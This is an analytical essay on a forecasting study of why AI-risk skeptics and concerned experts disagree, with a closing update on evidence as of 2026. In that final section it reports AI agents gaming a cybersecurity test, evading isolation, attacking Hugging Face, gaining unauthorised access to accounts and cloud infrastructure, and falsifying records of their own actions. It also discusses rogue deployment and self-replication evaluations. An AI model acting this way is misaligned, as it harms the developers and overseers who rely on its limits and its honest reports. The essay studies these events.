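Some pairs could expect the answer to remove much more of their disagreement than others could. It should remove about 23% for Flint and Riley, compared with about 5% for Blake and Yael, largely because Flint and Riley have such different expectations of what METR will find. Flint, a skeptic, gave the event a 1% chance, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%.

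Nine of the eleven skeptics would become more worried after a "yes", and the other two wouldn't change their forecasts. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5% if the result was real, fearing something like a computer virus that pursued a hidden goal and that nobody could track down. In the concerned group, eight members would become more worried but three would become less worried, which helps explain why the group's median would rise so little.

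Ume's estimate would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a dangerous AI capable of all this would probably hide its abilities from evaluators or take over, so one that openly demonstrated them would probably share human goals. Ume gave the event only a 6% chance, partly because testing such a system in a sufficiently open environment seemed too reckless for anyone to try.

### The question that would push the groups apart

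The strongest divergent crux was about researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The question was whether at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah would say by 2030 that their own estimates of the risk had halved. The concerned group's median forecast would be 6% if this happened and 32.4% if it didn't. The skeptics' median would be 0.10% either way. Gus, a skeptic, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me," so a change in their views wouldn't necessarily be a reason for Gus to change views too.

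The question should widen the gap because the skeptics thought the researchers were much less likely to change their minds. Under Riley's estimate of that chance, the expected disagreement between Riley and Claire, a skeptic, would stay about the same. Under Claire's much lower estimate, the researchers would almost certainly stay worried, which would make Riley more worried and increase the expected disagreement by about 13%.

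The same reasoning explains many of the other results. Because the skeptics' forecasts barely change in absolute terms, a question tends to be convergent if the skeptics expect the answer that would reassure the concerned group, and divergent if they expect the one that would alarm it. The ten most convergent questions were all about events that would raise the concerned group's median and that the skeptics thought less likely.

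The skeptics expected fewer dramatic events of almost every kind, not only bad ones. Their median probability was lower than the concerned group's on 30 of the 37 questions, including whether governments would enforce a six-month pause in AI research (3% against 5%) and whether corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level (5% against 12%). Their lower probabilities made convergence more likely on questions about dangerous abilities and divergence more likely on questions about safety measures.

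### What each group wanted to know

Rosenberg and colleagues also ranked the questions by how much each group expected to learn from them (value of information, or VOI). The table lists the top questions, except one about economic growth that won't be resolved until 2070. Every figure is a median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: skeptics / concerned | Skeptics' forecast of catastrophe if yes / no | Concerned group's forecast if yes / no |
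|---|---|---|---|
| **Top questions for skeptics** | | | |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% / 40% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 25% / 25% |
| An AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 0.3% / 2% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 20% / 20.9% |
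| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% / 30% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 17.8% |
| The US and China join a body that promotes AI safety standards | 15% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 17% / 22.2% |
| **Top questions for the concerned group** | | | |
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
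| METR or a similar body finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% / 25% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Experts agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5% / 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 23.8% |

The skeptics' list reflects their doubts about whether an AI could kill everyone and whether it would try to gain power at all. Evidence about lethal technology would raise their median forecast about fourfold but leave the concerned group's unchanged. The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether people were making progress on alignment. A theoretical solution would cut its median forecast to 2%, but the median skeptic's forecast wouldn't change. If each group had investigated only the questions that mattered most to it, much of what it learned would not have changed the other group's forecasts.

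However, the lists overlap more than this ranking by absolute value suggests. As a share of each person's maximum, the METR question ranks second for the skeptics, at 0.90%, and scores 1.35% for the concerned group. It is the best candidate for a question that both groups had reason to watch.

For each group, the most informative question on the list was whether people like them would change their minds. The question about superforecasters was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median skeptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. The question about alignment researchers was worth 2.43% to the concerned group and nothing to the median skeptic. Most skeptics therefore gave no weight to the other side's experts, though the concerned group gave some.

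If superforecasters became worried by 2030, a skeptic could reasonably infer that they had seen something convincing, so being swayed by them wouldn't have to mean simply following friends. But such a question doesn't identify what would convince them, and it can't help two people settle their disagreement now. Most of the skeptics were also superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, so they belonged to the group whose change of mind they were waiting for.

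Other questions on the list also depend on trust in the judges, since someone who distrusts them has little reason to care about their verdict. A panel of superforecasters would decide the question about lethal technology, and experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether alignment had a theoretical solution.

Many people also had a much better crux of their own than the group medians show. For the median skeptic, the best question was worth 9.5% of the maximum, and for the median concerned participant, it was worth 5.3%. These figures are probably too high, because the highest of up to 37 quick answers will often be a careless one. Even so, they suggest that two people looking for a crux should start with their own answers rather than their group's ranking.

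### Red flags and green flags

Some of the clearest red flags were too unlikely to be good cruxes. In the longer version of a question about two escalating AI disasters by 2030, the median skeptic would raise their forecast to 1.3% if the disasters happened, but gave them only a 0.25% chance. For the concerned group, the clearest red flag was a war between major powers, which would raise the group's median forecast to 40%.

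The two groups agreed about some green flags. A collapse in AI investment would lower the skeptics' median to 0.05% and the concerned group's to 10%. A six-month pause would lower the concerned group's to 9%, but the skeptics' only to 0.09%. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a slowdown mattered to them mainly because it would push the danger past 2100.

One green flag for the concerned group was a language model that never describes violence, whatever anyone types. It would lower the group's median to 8%. The developers would have to support the claim with robust theoretical reasoning as well as tests, and several participants said this requirement was what mattered to them. If people understood a model well enough to make that guarantee, they might also be able to rule out more dangerous behavior.

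### Popular questions that moved neither median

Six questions had no value to the median member of either group:

- whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them
- whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself
- whether Democrats and Republicans would differ at least twofold in how many saw AI as a top priority
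- whether four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models developing goals such as acquiring resources
- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents pursue such goals

The growth result surprised Rosenberg and colleagues, because people often treat economic growth as an early sign of powerful AI. Participants pointed out that growth could have other causes, and that the United States had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s without AI. The two groups also disagreed sharply about mandatory testing, which the concerned group thought 80% likely and the skeptics 10% likely. But the answer wouldn't change either group's median forecast of catastrophe, so the question wasn't a crux.

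A question could matter to some participants even if their group's median was zero. Four of the eight concerned participants who answered the growth question would have become more worried if growth was fast. The group's median was zero apparently because Rosenberg and colleagues took the lower of the two middle values when an even number of people had answered.

Poor wording probably explains some of the other zeros. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, yet the question about four published examples scored zero for both. Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. The METR question covers similar behavior but has a stricter standard, and it scored much higher.

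### Would explosive growth be good news?

The question that stays open until 2070 is whether world output will, in some year, be at least 15% higher than in any earlier year. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The highest skeptic forecast, 11.2%, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15%. For the concerned group, this was by far the most informative question in the exercise, worth 8.93% of the maximum.

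Ten of the 22 participants thought explosive growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. In the concerned group, six thought it would make a catastrophe less likely and five thought it would make one more likely.

Vincent and Stella were both in the concerned group, but their forecasts differed widely. They started at about 30% and 10%, respectively. With explosive growth, Vincent would go up to 60% and Stella would go down to 1%. Without it, Vincent would go down to 13.9% and Stella would go up to 19.8%.

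Vincent thought that an AI capable of transforming the economy would have a lot in common with one capable of destroying the world. Stella had read the question's rules, which exclude anything produced by AI outside human control. On that reading, a "yes" means that people have already learned to control extremely powerful systems, so a catastrophe would require a later system to defeat methods that had worked on earlier ones. Someone who missed that clause would have been forecasting a different event. But even people who read the rules the same way could disagree about whether a useful AI is more or less likely to be dangerous later.

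### Ten minutes, an hour and a different answer

Participants forecast the question about escalating AI disasters twice. It resolves "yes" if an AI-caused event kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days, and another event within three years of it kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median forecast was higher after a "yes" (37%) than after a "no" (23.3%). When they later spent about an hour on it, their median was lower after a "yes" (17%) than after a "no" (23.4%).

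Either answer is reasonable. The disasters would show that AI was powerful and poorly controlled, but they might also frighten governments into acting while there was still time. People who spend an hour on the question have longer to think of the second possibility. But only a few people's answers reversed the median. Six of the eight who answered the short version would have become more worried, compared with three of the seven who answered the long one. A group median also describes these people poorly, since in the long version one participant would have gone to 90% after a "yes" and another to 6%.

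The wording also covered very different disasters. Two sufficiently expensive accidents would make the answer "yes" even if nobody died. In May 2023 the staff added clarifications to the long version, for example that a terrorist's AI-designed bioweapon would count but a fall in share prices would not. People who had answered the short version didn't have these clarifications.

Forecasts about regulation, which were supposed to help explain why the two groups disagreed, were just as unstable. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had proposed twelve AI policies for the United States. The short version of the question was whether the country would be implementing at least four of them by 2030, and the median forecast was 15% among skeptics and 65% in the concerned group. The long version required five, which is harder, yet the skeptics' median rose to 50% while the concerned group's fell to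 36%, so the skeptics' median was now the higher one. Some participants answered only one version, and political news may have affected the later forecasts.

The concerned group's expectations about policy also fit poorly with what its members did. In the short version, the group's median would have been 20% if the policies were adopted and 22.9% otherwise. Yet three members lowered their forecasts during the exercise because of public and political reactions to AI, which suggests that people may not know in advance what will change their minds.

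### What did the METR question mean to the people answering it?

Even the best convergent crux left a lot to interpretation. An AI could avoid deactivation by renting servers from several companies, so that surviving copies could replace any that were shut down, or by breaking into secure computing centers, which would be much harder. Zoe, from the concerned group, doubted that a model could do even the first by 2030, because cloud computing leaves records that investigators can follow.

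Some skeptics gave the event a fairly high probability because they doubted the judges. Blake, who gave it 15%, thought evaluators might push a model into behavior that they would then count as dangerous, and would have given a "far, far lower" probability that a model would do these things unprompted in the real world. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to find that the criteria had technically been met. Another skeptic, James, noted that the abilities might be very weak and that discovering them would probably make people work harder on safety.

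A skeptic who expects a weak or biased "yes" has little reason to react to it. More precise wording could help, for instance by specifying which kinds of shutdown the model must survive, but it couldn't settle whether the evaluators deserve trust.

### How reliable are the rankings?

At most eleven people in each group answered each question, so a few unusual answers could move a question far up or down the list. The skeptics' median value for the METR question was 0.90% of the maximum in the long version but 0.05% in the short one. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that participants also changed their forecasts of catastrophe during the study, so the same person may have a different baseline from one question to the next. Yael's baseline was 22.9% for the METR question and 17.5% for one about robots.

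Rosenberg and colleagues tested the rankings by repeatedly drawing eleven people at random from each group, with repeats allowed, and ranking the questions again. For the concerned group, the question about explosive growth ranked above almost every other question in every draw, and the one about alignment researchers did nearly as well. Those two results are unlikely to depend on a few individuals, though they could depend on how the institute recruited the group.

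The skeptics' ranking was much less certain. Their top question, about superforecasters changing their minds, ranked above each of the others in only about 75% of draws. Their sixth question, about regulation, ranked above the seventh in about 50% of draws, and the order in the lower half of the list was mostly noise.

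## Why did the two camps still disagree?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the two groups barely converged. The groups may not have engaged with each other's arguments or understood them. They may have expected different things to happen by 2030, or they may have expected different things in the longer term. Or they may have had different worldviews that would divide them on other subjects too. Several of these could be true at once.

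### Did they understand each other?

Some readers of the 2022 results suspected ignorance on both sides. Scott Alexander complained that the forecasters hadn't absorbed the case for AI risk. Peter McCluskey admitted he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them.

At the end of the 2023 exercise, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group identified the other's arguments well. The skeptics argued that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory is no substitute for evidence. The concerned group listed all three as the skeptics' arguments. The concerned group's arguments included the speed of progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to hurry, and the skeptics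 listed all of those. Blake, a skeptic, answered in the voice of the concerned group, complaining about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness."

One argument is missing from the skeptics' version, at least as Rosenberg and colleagues summarize it. Yael, from the concerned group, wrote that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Yet three skeptics named the reverse argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, as their main disagreement with the other side. The omission may mean little, since Yael was the only concerned participant quoted as giving the argument in the survey. But the argument was central to how several members of the concerned group reasoned.

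People can also list someone's arguments without seeing how they lead to the conclusion. On a call with Wesley, from the concerned group, Blake said that AI might well become capable of causing extinction, that current safeguards didn't look sufficient, and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley could repeat each of these claims but couldn't see how they led to Blake's forecast of one in a thousand. Blake conceded that the claims might seem inconsistent with the forecast. Wesley would have failed a harder test of understanding, which is to predict the other person's forecast from their arguments.

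Some participants also felt misread. On April 5, Eve, a skeptic, posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, who leads technical work on AI at Yandex. It criticizes a well-known thought experiment in which an AI kills everyone because its owner told it to make as many paper clips as possible. Plakhov argues that engineers would instead reward the system for making plenty of paper clips within limits on time and cost, so it would gain nothing by seizing the world's resources.

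Wesley replied on April 21 that most researchers who worry about AI don't hold the view Plakhov attacks, and linked to a paper arguing that systems with limited goals can seek power too. Eve accused Wesley of "pattern-matching" instead of engaging with the argument. Wesley suspected that Eve had searched the paper for "regularization," the technical name for such limits, and dismissed the paper when the word didn't appear. By April 24, Eve had taken the blame for the heated tone, and the two had agreed to discuss how dangerous the more limited kind of power-seeking would be. Reaching that agreement had taken almost a third of the project.

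Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. The institute didn't ask directly whether people felt understood, but some volunteered that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this first explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The participants clearly knew the main arguments on both sides, so Alexander's complaint doesn't apply to them, but it is much less certain that they understood why those arguments persuaded the other side.

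### When would AI take over, and would it kill everyone?

Different expectations about the years before 2030 explain little of the disagreement, since any single question about that period accounted for only about 5–10% of it.

Longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with the median skeptic giving it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never."

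The skeptics gave several reasons why powerful AI might take centuries to become dominant. A few important tasks could still need people long after AI could do the rest, as has happened with driving. Controlling physical resources would require much better robots. People might also decide not to use the technology widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

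The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, objected that many technologies help improve themselves without causing explosive progress. For example, trucks deliver parts for more trucks, and engineers use computer chips to design better ones. Kim also pointed out that AI companies could already hire far more researchers and choose not to. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that good researchers are scarce and take years to train, while a company could copy an AI researcher cheaply. Dean, another skeptic, answered that the copies would need chips and data centers, which also take years to build.

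The groups also disagreed about whether a dominant AI would have any reason to kill everyone. Gus, a skeptic, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find that high. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but don't hunt to extinction. The concerned group replied that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else, even if it didn't want people dead.

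One exchange came close to a double crux. Flint, a skeptic, doubted that an AI would make the enormous effort needed to wipe people out when it could exploit them instead. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if killing everyone took less than 0.1% of the AI's resources. Flint agreed that it would, and Pascal said they would change their own forecast if shown proof that killing everyone would always be difficult.

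Pascal thought the answer depended on how much power AI would eventually control. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for thirty years, output would be about 66 times as large, and Pascal doubted that extermination would take such a small share of AI's resources even then. If growth were 30% a year, output would be more than 2,000 times as large, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that the share would be that small. Comparing these cases helped both of them see what they disagreed about, but nothing that happens by 2030 could settle the disagreement.

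### Do they agree about the next thousand years?

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also surveyed everyone about a wider range of disasters over a longer period. The severe outcomes were human extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in well-being below 4 out of 10 in the median country, where it was about 5.7 at the time. AI had to be responsible, either by itself or because people misused it. These were the median forecasts:

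| At least one severe outcome | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% to get totals of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics' forecasts for the three periods add up to 39.6% rather than 30%, because medians of separate answers don't have to be consistent with each other. The two groups' totals are close either way.

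Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Someone with the concerned group's median answers expects the annual risk to fall more than tenfold after 2100, while someone with the skeptics' median answers expects it to rise by about a third. If nothing terrible had happened by 2100, the skeptic would then be more worried, with a forecast of 13% for the following century against less than 5% for the concerned person. Pascal suggested on the forum that the concerned group saw this century as an unusually dangerous "time of perils," which fits these figures.

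But most of the apparent agreement comes from the wording of the question. At the end of the exercise, the groups' median odds of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed about 208-fold. Their median odds of the wider range of outcomes differed only about 6.5-fold for the same period and about 1.6-fold over a thousand years. In log odds, the wider definition accounts for roughly 70% of the narrowing and the longer period for the rest.

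The wider definition also lets the two groups give similar answers while thinking of different events. If we add up the median forecasts for each outcome before 2100, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the skeptics'. Most of the skeptics' total comes from futures in which AI makes life miserable for a still-large population, often because people use it for things like mass surveillance.

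The exercise's definition of existential catastrophe excluded a hell on earth with billions of people in it, although Matthews (2024), writing in Vox, summarized the definition as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth." The skeptics considered that excluded outcome far more likely than extinction. Both groups agree that AI could eventually do enormous harm, which is a good reason for both to support precautions. But the survey doesn't show that they agree about extinction in the long run, because it had no separate question about extinction after 2100.

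### Many things going wrong, or many things going right

The worldview explanation is that the two groups made different assumptions when they knew little. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

The skeptics had good reasons to distrust long theoretical arguments. Blake listed past warnings that had seemed well reasoned, including predictions of disaster from overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. Blake thought such theories usually fail because the world has more interacting factors than anyone can track, and because people respond to a danger as it grows.

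A forecast of extinction by 2100 also has to get the date right. Wesley compared AI development to a car with a stuck accelerator. Blake replied that a crash wouldn't be surprising, but that the concerned group was predicting one between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years, so anyone who predicts extinction within the next 77 needs strong evidence.

The concerned group thought that this record is little evidence about a situation humans have never faced. No earlier technology could outthink the people who made it. The nearest precedent might be the arrival of humans, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents. An unpredictable world doesn't make survival more likely, either. "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley asked. People need quite specific conditions to stay alive, so there is no reason to expect that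 nearly all unforeseen futures will be good for them.

Teshi, from the concerned group, called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure." A skeptic lists the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, then multiplies their probabilities. A concerned person lists the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and multiplies those. Suppose there are five such things, including whether developers can align AI and whether governments act in time, and each has the same independent chance of going wrong:

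| Chance that each goes wrong | Risk if all five must go wrong | Risk if one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 0.00006% | 25% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |

Suppose a skeptic thinks a catastrophe would require five independent things to go wrong, and gives each a 25% chance. Their forecast of catastrophe is about 0.1%. A concerned person who thinks any one of the five would be enough, and gives each only a 5.6% chance, arrives at about 25%. That forecast is 250 times as high, even though the concerned person is more optimistic about each of the five.

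Both methods give results that are too extreme if the five things tend to go wrong together. A careless society might fail at several of them, which raises the skeptic's figure, and a careful one might succeed at all of them, which lowers the concerned person's. If all five always turn out the same way and each has a 50% chance of going wrong, both methods give 50%.

The choice between the two defaults therefore depends partly on whether another safeguard will be enough if one fails, which is a factual question people can discuss. Flint thought extinction became very unlikely if even one step toward it failed. Wesley's view was somewhere in between. Wesley named two technical problems: supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and preventing those systems from deceiving people. Wesley thought humanity would probably be fine if researchers solved both, and that its chances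 would be about even if they didn't.

There is some evidence that the difference in outlook extends beyond AI. The experts in the 2022 tournament were more worried than the superforecasters about every cause of extinction. But the gap was much larger for AI, so a general difference in outlook can't be the whole explanation. Each group also gave little weight to the prospect of the other side's experts changing their minds, which suggests that they distrusted each other's reasoning as well as each other's facts.

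The rest of the evidence for this explanation is mostly what the staff noticed in the discussions. They didn't measure anyone's trust in theoretical arguments or check whether it predicted forecasts on other subjects. Facts can also change people's worldviews. One concerned participant's forecast fell after they learned more about how early humans had affected related species.

### What podcast guests disagree about

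*Why They Disagree* studied people who weren't trying to resolve their disagreements. It analyzed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series popular with scientists and technologists, up to March 2026. Language models broke down what the guests said about AI into premises and labeled each as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. The study then paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones, and 82% of the more than 9,000 pairs contradicted each other.

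For the contradictory pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The researchers compared how often each type of premise caused a root disagreement with how often it appeared in the arguments:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
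| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests often discussed current facts but seldom disagreed about them. They mostly disagreed about what AI would do and what would follow. Twelve pessimists argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI wouldn't have dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals' drives evolved. These disagreements are close to those about timing and goals in the 2023 exercise, and finding them in a different group makes the long-term explanation more credible.

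The low figure for values is less certain because speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. The researchers point out that the 2023 exercise also found little moral conflict, even though its participants had months to bring up their values. But those participants were forecasting how likely a catastrophe was, which gave them little reason to discuss their values. There were still hints of a difference. One skeptic expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power and would, in most situations, be upset if it didn't.

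The study can't rule out the worldview explanation, because none of the five labels covers how much trust a theoretical argument deserves. If Blake and Wesley had been guests on the podcast, the models would probably have recorded a dispute about causes, but not why they found different causal claims believable.

### Explanations that the exercise couldn't test

People may also keep their forecasts for reasons that have little to do with the arguments, such as motivated reasoning, in which people look for evidence that supports what they already want to believe. Karger and colleagues suspected something like this in the 2022 tournament, because the most worried participants gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

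However, someone who sincerely expected dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would show the same pattern. The same participants also overestimated how worried others were, but that could come from spending time with people who agreed with them, as McCluskey had. Skeptics can have motives too, since a forecaster with a reputation for accuracy might not want to look alarmist.

Group loyalty is just as hard to isolate. Each group gave weight to changes of mind on its own side, but the exercise couldn't show why. Participants might infer that new evidence had appeared, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is more likely, or they might just want to fit in. Researchers could separate these explanations by attributing the same argument to different people and checking whether participants found it more persuasive when it was attributed to someone on their own side.

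The staff also noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by email, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the institute's findings guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody took a personality test. A simpler explanation for the skeptics' habits is that most of them were superforecasters, and people earn that title by patiently working through a lot of questions. Even a real difference in personality wouldn't show which group was right about AI.

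The way the institute chose participants probably matters more. The skeptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, and anyone the more worried participants persuaded there would probably not have qualified as a skeptic. The concerned group included AI safety researchers, who might have had to question their careers if they changed their minds substantially. Selection could explain much of why another eight weeks of argument changed these 22 participants' views so little, though it can't explain why people disagree about AI in the first place.

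## Have the 2023 cruxes begun to resolve, and has anyone moved?

The 22 participants barely changed their views in eight weeks, but most of their questions were about whether something would happen by 2030, and about half of that time had passed by December 2026. Early answers to such questions are nearly always "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. The answer most likely to bring the two groups closer together is that evaluators still find no dangerous abilities at the end of 2030, and that can't be known yet.

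No panel appears to have ruled on any of the questions yet. For six of them, the last column of this table applies the wording in Rosenberg and colleagues' appendix to the public evidence. The percentages are the groups' median forecasts from 2023.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics / concerned | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | Partly met |
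| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% / 30% | Apparently met |
| An AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% / 17% | Unmet |
| An AI is responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% / 10% | Met |
| An AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030 | 19% / 33% | Not yet due, but close |
| The superforecasters of 2022, surveyed again in 2030, put the risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | Not yet due |

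### Copying, resources and shutdown

The METR question resolves "yes" only if models can make "detailed and executable plans for duplicating themselves," obtain the resources they need to run and replicate, and "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" outside a controlled environment. METR or a project with similar goals must establish this by its own standard of what counts as effective. If several such projects disagree, a panel will go by what most of the projects believe.

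The first part is easier to meet than it sounds, because a model needs only a workable plan for copying itself and doesn't have to carry it out. The best evidence comes from *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (the numbers that define it), copying them onto other computers and keeping the copies running. Five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replicating, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

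AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found further improvement, but "only in controlled, simplified environments." The 2023 rules require real-world conditions or a close simulation of them, so these results don't count as a "yes". They are also a year old. In 2026, AISI reported that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months, and that this pace had increased.

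For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether the agents they used internally might start a "rogue deployment", meaning that the agents would run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary that METR (2026) published in June, the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. This is close to the 2023 question, but a rogue deployment would not necessarily survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

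A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

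The incident adds little to the evidence about agents copying themselves to other computers. More than 50 agents were exchanging messages within hours and about 1,200 within days, but OpenAI had launched all of them. METR's main findings don't include any agent copying itself to another computer.

It adds much more to the evidence about resources. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed accounts at four outside services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Working together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. It is now hard to argue that leading models can't acquire resources nobody meant them to have, though a strict reader could object that the agents were pursuing a better test score,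 while the question is about resources for running and replicating.

The third part has the least evidence. The attack wound down on July 12, after many of the agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. METR's main findings don't suggest that the agents resisted being stopped, but this doesn't prove that they would have failed, because they may not have tried.

Some of the models tried to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The models did this mainly because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers. Ume, from the concerned group, had predicted in 2023 that a dangerous AI would probably hide its abilities from evaluators, and the falsified records are a small step in that direction.

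METR was explaining one week of activity and did not judge whether the models met the three-part standard, so the question remains open. But with four years left, the evidence is strong for one part and growing for another, and the relevant abilities are improving quickly. The median skeptic's forecast of 1% already looks much harder to defend than the concerned group's 25%.

### Would the skeptics accept this evidence?

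Blake, a skeptic, had worried that evaluators might push a model into behavior and then count that behavior as dangerous. Nobody asked these agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that they joined in despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This weakens Blake's objection but doesn't remove it, because the test did instruct the agents to hack something, and many of them had no legitimate way to succeed.

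Readers made the same point in comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One cited METR's estimate that 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and argued that the test itself was a significant cause of the attack. A skeptic could accept every fact in METR's account and still think we learn little from it about how models behave in ordinary work.

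The commenters also distrusted the arrangement between METR and OpenAI. They feared that investigators would be too gentle, because OpenAI controlled their access and could redact non-public information. The skeptics of 2023 had the opposite concern. Eve, one of them, had thought that safety organizations would be too eager to find dangerous abilities. The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, mostly a model that had taken part in the incident on a smaller scale. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

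### A model that its developer disabled

The question about disabling an AI ranked fourth among the skeptics' cruxes. It resolves "yes" if a developer attempts to "disable or destroy" one of its own AI systems that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system seeks power in any of several listed ways. The list includes a system that "autonomously engages in hacking/cyber attacks."

OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. It hasn't published the model's cost, but leading models cost far more than $10 million. One commenter suspected that OpenAI withdrew the model partly to protect research secrets. Even if true, that wouldn't rule out a "yes", because the rules require only that the shutdown come after the power-seeking. The remaining argument against a "yes" is that the model wasn't acting autonomously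 because it was taking a hacking test, but that is hard to defend when the agents recognized that they had gone beyond the test.

Rosenberg and colleagues had scored this question as a mildly convergent crux. Both groups thought a "no" was more likely, and a "no" would have reassured the concerned group. After a "yes", however, the median forecasts of catastrophe would be 0.20% for the skeptics and 30% for the concerned group. The gap would widen from 19.9 percentage points at the end of the exercise to 29.8, while the ratio of their odds would hardly change, rising from about 208 to about 214.

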